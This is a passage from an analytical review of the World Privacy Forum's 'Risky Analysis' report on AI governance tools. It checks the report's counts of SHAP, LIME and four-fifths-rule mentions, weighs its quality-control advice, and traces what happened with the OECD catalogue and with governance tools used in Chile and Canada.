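Kaye and Dixon write in their findings that at least 12 entries in the OECD catalogue include the flagged measures, but Appendix C lists 15. Nine of the 15 involve Shapley values, three involve LIME and three involve the four-fifths rule. The figure of 12 covers only the explanation methods, Shapley values and LIME. The sentence in the findings also refers to fairness measures, so it should give 15.

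"Risky Analysis" also miscounts the national government tools that refer to SHAP or LIME. It gives the number as six, with a multilateral catalogue "in addition", but its footnote lists four national tools (Chile's, India's and the two from Singapore) and two multilateral ones (the Inter-American Development Bank's and the OECD's). Six is therefore the total for both kinds, and the main text counts the OECD catalogue twice. The table of results also leaves out the Bank's mention of Aequitas, which the report describes elsewhere.

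The 15 catalogue entries include SHAP and LIME twice each, because the OECD lists each of them once as a metric and once as a tool (the second LIME page is the OECD's *lime*). AI Fairness 360 and InterpretML also have two pages each, according to the footnotes, but Kaye and Dixon count each of them once. The total would be 17 if every page were counted and 13 if every method were counted once.

Two of those 13 do not explain a model's output. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes Beta Shapley as a "data valuation framework" that grew out of Data Shapley. Chen and Fan (2026) describe data valuation as giving each item of data a number for its contribution to a model's performance. Beta Shapley drops the condition that these contributions must add up to the total.

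These methods use Shapley's formula to value training data. For a lending model, SHAP divides one decision among features such as income and credit history, whereas Data Shapley divides the model's accuracy among the past loans in its training data. Data Shapley can help a developer find a wrongly labelled record, but it cannot tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan. Data valuation may have other faults, and Chen and Fan report that researchers do not agree on what makes a method good. But the evidence that data scientists misread SHAP charts, or that a dishonest company can fool LIME, does not apply to it. Without these two methods, the catalogue has 11 distinct flagged items. The headline figure stays the same because the catalogue counts as one tool however many entries it has.

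### Whether "off-label" fits

Kaye told Hendrix that *Risky Analysis* borrows the term "off-label" from drug prescribing and uses it to mean applying a measure out of context. The term fits Veritas's use of the four-fifths rule well, because the consortium's test cases were credit scoring, marketing, insurance underwriting and fraud detection in Singapore, not hiring in the United States.

The term "off-label" does not suit LIME. The OECD describes LIME as a way to explain individual predictions by any type of machine learning model, which is what its inventors designed it to do, so an agency that uses it to explain a classifier is using it as intended. Critics object that LIME can give unstable or misleading explanations even then.

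SHAP is only slightly different. Its formula comes from game theory, but its stated purpose is to interpret models, and Kaye and Dixon note that statisticians have used Shapley values to rank features for decades. The report's full phrase, "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context", is broad enough to cover both methods as "unsuitable", but its table of the seven tools puts every measure under the heading "off-label".

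The two faults need different remedies. A note saying that the four-fifths rule is meant for US hiring would prevent much of its misuse. A similar note on LIME would not help, since people already use it for its stated purpose. They need to know when its explanations are stable enough to rely on. If the finding covered only strictly off-label use, it would exclude the tools from Chile and India and leave the five with some link to the four-fifths rule. Given the doubt about the GAO, even five may be too many.

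### What the count leaves unmeasured

Kaye and Dixon state that their findings come from selected tools, "not the universe of all tools". The eighteen tools were not a random sample, so the seven-in-eighteen share can't be generalized to all governance tools. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to about 61%. Kaye and Dixon also acknowledge that researchers and practitioners disagree about how well the flagged measures work.

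"Risky Analysis" shows that criticised measures had reached official guidance, but not how often anyone relied on them or with what result. Kaye and Dixon ran none of the tools and did not count how many organisations follow them. A mention of SHAP can hurt somebody only if a developer reads the document, uses the method, draws a wrong conclusion from it and acts on that conclusion, and no other check catches the mistake.

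Several people behind the study had ties to the tools it flags. According to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Dixon helped create the OECD catalogue. The reviewer Cristina Pombo Rivera has a similar tie to the Inter-American Development Bank's kit. Maria Paz Hermosilla, whom the authors interviewed, directs a laboratory at the university that took part in the Chilean project. All three tools are among the seven, although such ties would be a reason to go easy on them. Any influence is more likely to show in the descriptions of the tools, which are generally favorable, than in the count.

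### How the press reported the finding

Press accounts stated the claim more strongly. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools "include 'faulty fixes'", which it explained as problematic or ineffective techniques. It also wrote that the GAO had "touted" AI Fairness 360, though the GAO had only cited it as an example. Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reported that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", including poor vetting and missing documentation. Kaye and Dixon do complain about documentation, but they did not use it to calculate the 38%.

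Andrews also wrote that three tools explicitly referred to the four-fifths rule. Only one governance tool names it, and three is the number of software packages that Kaye and Dixon traced to the rule. The article also gives the mistaken figure of six national tools, this time as six of the 18.

Some of the stronger wording came from Kaye as well as from journalists. She told Hendrix that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", and only later in the interview said that the tools mentioned the measures or suggested using them. She also said that the authors were not calling the approaches bad and had found much thoughtful work. She told VentureBeat that India was among the countries where the four-fifths rule had turned up in tools. The study's table lists only SHAP and LIME for the Indian document, though she may have been thinking of other tools. She was more cautious about Veritas,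 the one tool that names the rule, telling Andrews that the researchers did not know enough to say how much the reference affected the way the algorithm works.

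## Checking and documenting a governance tool: the report's advice and what came of it

Kaye and Dixon looked for criticised measures by reading documents, but they want the makers and publishers of governance tools to go further and test each tool before anyone relies on it. Their advice draws on quality control in older fields, such as engineering and medicine. It consists of a testing cycle, a list of documents that should come with every tool, and a framework for catalogues.

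### The testing cycle

Kaye and Dixon take the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle from ISO 9001, a widely used international standard for quality management, though the cycle is decades older. An organisation plans a process and defines success, carries out the process, checks the results, and corrects any shortcomings before starting again. Kaye and Dixon also mention a variant, Plan-Do-Study-Act. The Deming Institute distinguishes the two because "check" tends to mean asking only whether a change succeeded or failed.

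Suppose a software maker applies the cycle to a plugin that uses SHAP to explain a bank's credit decisions.

**Plan.** The maker writes down the plugin's purpose, which is to name the main reason for each refusal, and its context: applications with a dozen columns, some correlated, and bank staff with no training in statistics. The maker then lists the risks, picks varied test data that resemble real applications, and sets a pass mark, such as naming the right reason in 950 of 1,000 test cases.

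Checking the plugin requires cases with a known answer. The maker could build a simple model that adds 3 points for each unit of income above the average and 2 points for each unit of credit history above the average, using data in which income and credit history are unrelated. An applicant one unit below average on income and two units below on credit history loses 3 points for income and 4 for credit history. The plugin should return −3 and −4 and show credit history as the main reason.

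In the **Do** step, the maker runs the tests and then tries to fool the plugin, for instance by repeating the published attack in which a biased model passed as harmless. If the attack works, the plugin may still suit a bank debugging its own model, but an outside auditor should not depend on it.

In the Check step, outside experts review the method as well as the score. They ask how many data sets and settings the maker tried, and whether the product does what its description says. They might object that the test model was too easy, because income and credit history are usually correlated in real applications.

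In the **Act** stage, the maker publishes the method and the results, with a prominent notice that non-experts can understand. If the plugin identified the right reason in 970 cases with unrelated features but only 800 with correlated ones, the notice should give both figures. The maker also discloses who paid for the work and who can change the code, opens a channel for complaints, and repeats the cycle.

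### Whether the measure fits the policy

A tool can pass every test and still measure the wrong thing. ISO 9001 defines quality as the degree to which something meets its requirements, and the maker usually sets those requirements. Software that calculates the four-fifths ratio perfectly is high quality by this definition, even if people use it where that ratio is the wrong measure.

Kaye and Dixon therefore also point to measurement modelling, which Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting* describes as a structured way to reveal gaps between a measurement system's results and policy goals. The method comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach applied it to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They start from the fact that nobody can directly observe qualities such as fairness or creditworthiness. People infer them from things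 they can count, using assumptions that they should state and test. A good measure must be valid, meaning it captures the intended quality, and reliable, meaning it gives similar results when repeated. LIME has a reliability problem because its random samples change.

The four-fifths ratio may not measure what an agency needs to know. Suppose a benefits agency whose policy is to pay valid claims receives 1,000 claims from men and 1,000 from women, and approves 600 from each group. The ratio of approval rates is a perfect 1.00. But if 600 of the men's claims and 800 of the women's were valid, at least 200 women with valid claims got nothing, while every man with a valid claim could have been paid. The ratio measures how evenly the policy was applied only if valid claims are equally common in both groups. To check whether they are, the agency would have to re-examine a sample of claims by hand.

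### Documents and catalogues

Kaye and Dixon did not set out to study documentation, but they kept noticing how inconsistent it was. Drawing on standards for software and consumer products, they suggest that each tool should come with:

- an introduction to its purpose, main features and intended users
- a user manual, including system requirements and troubleshooting if the tool is software
- "socio-technical" documentation of how the tool works, what it connects to, and the settings and human involvement it is meant for
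- tutorials and case studies
- a version history
- a contact for support, ideally with a formal complaints procedure
- a statement of funding and conflicts of interest.

The list has no separate entry for settings where people should not use the tool, although this is what a developer would most need to know about the four-fifths rule. In its comments to NIST, the World Privacy Forum did ask for instructions on suitable and unsuitable contexts, along with the results of any validation tests.

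For catalogues, Kaye and Dixon adapted a framework that the OECD published in 2021. OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* was written to help people compare tools, and it became the basis of the OECD catalogue. Comparison is a more modest aim than quality control, since a catalogue can record a tool's type and target users without anyone knowing whether it works. Kaye and Dixon's version has ten parts:

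| Part | What the catalogue records |
|---|---|
| General information | Name, context of use, description, links, organisation, country, date |
| Technical specifications | Type of tool, compatible platforms, stages of an AI system's life covered |
| Target audience | Intended users, policy areas, geographical scope |
| Usability and accessibility | Ease of use, accessibility standards, skills and money needed |
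| Trustworthiness metrics | Fit with AI principles, ethics, privacy, security |
| Performance and effectiveness | Maturity, case studies, validity and reliability, user reviews |
| Update and maintenance | How often the tool changes, available support |
| Cost and licensing | Price of use and testing, type of licence |
| Data policy | Users' control over their data, whether the tool trains on it, copyright |
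| Transparency and conflict of interest | Funders, commercial interests, affiliations, donors of the code |

The most notable additions to the OECD's framework are the last two parts, the data policy and the conflict-of-interest notice. Kaye and Dixon drew their additions from ISO standards, data protection law and product safety law. A data policy matters most for an online service to which a bank uploads its customers' records, and hardly matters for a printed checklist. The conflict-of-interest notice applies more widely. An agency would learn from a notice for AI Fairness 360, for example, that IBM developed the software before donating it to a foundation.

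### How good the advice is

Kaye and Dixon argue for these procedures largely by analogy with mature industries. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically applied this kind of quality assessment to governance tools, and that the procedures need testing and adapting.

The analogy is weakest on feedback. When a pump leaks or a drug makes patients ill, somebody usually notices, and the maker can correct the fault. A wrong explanation of a refused loan looks much like a right one, so a maker could repeat the cycle many times and learn little. Testing on artificial models with known answers helps, but people most want explanations of models whose workings they don't know.

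The cycle also suits software better than documents, and most of the eighteen tools are documents. It is hard to imagine how someone could attack a questionnaire, other than by filling it in dishonestly. A publisher could still test one with little effort by asking several teams to complete it for the same AI system. If one team rates the risk "moderate" and another rates it "high", the questions or the scoring need work.

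The documentation advice is easier to accept because it takes little work and does not depend on an agreed test of whether a tool works. But a form that developers fill in themselves has the same weakness as any self-assessment, and the catalogue framework does not specify who should check the answers about validity and reliability.

### The replies from the OECD and NIST

The World Privacy Forum wanted NIST to develop recommendations for creating, evaluating and using governance tools, and the OECD to produce a best-practice framework for them.

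Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew of the report's concerns and agreed with them. But she said it could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse any. It was working on a way for people to report problems, and it took feedback on specific tools, including options for adversarial testing of SHAP and LIME. Kaye later told Hendrix that the OECD had also talked about better documentation, which is not among the steps Andrews reports.

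Perset's point about resources is reasonable for a large catalogue with open submissions, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the flagged entries unchanged, since there were only 15 of them and the criticism was already published.

In 2024, the Forum asked NIST in writing to carry out basic testing of governance tools and to set common practices for labelling them. NIST had invited comments because of tasks given to it by President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Forum also joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2024, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance*, but so did more than 200 other organisations, and membership does not mean that NIST took up the proposals. In March 2025, the Forum again asked the US government to support an environment for evaluating the tools, in *WPF provides comments on U.S. AI Action Plan*,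 so it evidently did not think the government had built one.

### The OECD catalogue in 2026

The OECD now gives conflicting accounts of its checks. On the catalogue's main page, it writes that its secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but the disclaimer at the foot of the same page still describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". In separate disclosures, the OECD adds that it does not independently verify information from third parties. Perhaps the secretariat checks the entries but not whether the tools work, though the OECD does not make this clear.

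Some entries are now added automatically. A program collects popular AI projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and ChatGPT fills in fields such as the AI principle each project serves. The OECD says it reviews these labels afterwards. It gives the popularity cut-off as the top 1% of projects in one place and the top 10% in another. Either cut-off is a poor way to screen out the faults that worried Kaye and Dixon. SHAP has 11,500 stars on GitHub, and some of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted their tools because the tools were popular.

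The automated system added a toolkit for explaining black-box models on 3 September 2026. The entry, OECD's *explainX/explainx* (2026), includes an "AI Validation Analysis" and a score of 4 out of 5. The analysis compares the toolkit's stated aims with the OECD's objectives, and counts fairness in its favour because the developers describe it as able to "surface bias". The analysis reports no test of the explanations, and no user had submitted a use case. A developer could easily mistake the score for a mark of quality, the kind of misreading Kaye and Dixon warned about.

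SHAP and LIME are still in the OECD's catalogue. An older entry for SHAP described it fairly neutrally, as a method that assigns each feature an importance value. The current entry calls it "theoretically sound" and does not mention the criticisms. It also wrongly lists "feature independence" among the desirable properties that SHAP satisfies. Independence is an assumption behind common ways of estimating SHAP scores, and the scores are hardest to interpret when features are correlated. The SHAP and LIME pages both give 18,717 citations, a figure that two separate methods are unlikely to share.

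The catalogue's scope is also loose. In June 2026 the OECD added FlowMS, software that looks for anomalies in water use in Amazon's buildings. It is not a tool for checking AI systems. Other tools added that year do test language models or control AI agents, two uses the 2023 survey hardly covered.

### What happened when agencies used the tools

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) studies some of the tools in use, comparing examples from Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concludes that publishers should assess a tool adequately before release, but that some faults may appear only when people use it in practice. This qualifies the 2023 advice, because a publisher that tests thoroughly beforehand will still need reports from users.

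Kaye's earlier case studies show what such reports can reveal. Her Chilean case in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) covers SUSESO, the social security agency, where about 80 people handled some 200,000 medical claims in a year. The agency used ChileCompra's bidding terms to buy a model to speed up medical leave claims and an audit of an existing model for mental health claims.

Moya, the official in charge of both projects, thought the terms gave too much weight to price and too little to a vendor's experience with bias, security and explainability. A search of the document for SHAP or LIME would not have found this fault. He still credited the terms with making vendors analyse the impact of their systems and with persuading colleagues in other units, such as finance, to take the ethical criteria seriously. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports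 that many vendors, including large ones, did not know the ethical concepts, so the project team had to write guides for them.

The agency's models for Chilean medical claims were evaluated with two fairness metrics, one of which was the disparate impact ratio, a formula rooted in US hiring law. Kaye does not report the ratios or say whether anyone applied the 0.8 threshold. Moya worried that people who want to automate decisions entirely can cite a low measured risk of bias as support. He wanted models only to assist human decision-makers, and the bidding terms included no guidance on that. This is the closest example in Kaye's case studies to the "false confidence" that she and Dixon predicted, although Moya describes a worry rather than a decision that went wrong.

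ChileCompra revoked the bidding terms in December 2023, after about a year, because of a new procurement law and not because of the faults that Kaye and Dixon had found. The replacement guidance was voluntary. The March 2026 version, summarised in OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026), is also voluntary and suggests contract clauses on algorithmic audits and data protection assessments. The OECD catalogue still lists the revoked terms in its entry *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*, although the OECD says it removes entries that nobody has updated for two years.

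Canada has revised its Algorithmic Impact Assessment repeatedly since making it compulsory in 2019, in something like a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how officials added questions about personal data and adjusted the scoring to match. In 2023 they began asking agencies to consider effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Officials told Kaye that assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them alongside computer scientists. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) records a further revision of the wording. The revisions began well before the World Privacy Forum's report, so they are not evidence of its influence.

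By August 2024 Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them for immigration systems. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye about one for a system that sorts work permit applications from young people. The immigration department had published a supporting analysis with it, which lawyers had often requested without success. The lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants. They could not have learned this from the risk score alone, which supports Kaye and Dixon's emphasis on documentation.

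Independent research supports the report's broader concern more than its specific finding. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and surveyed several hundred audit tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but these often lacked what auditors needed to hold anyone accountable. The auditors also needed help with other tasks, such as discovering harms and pressing for change afterwards. Better quality control over SHAP or the four-fifths rule would not provide that help.
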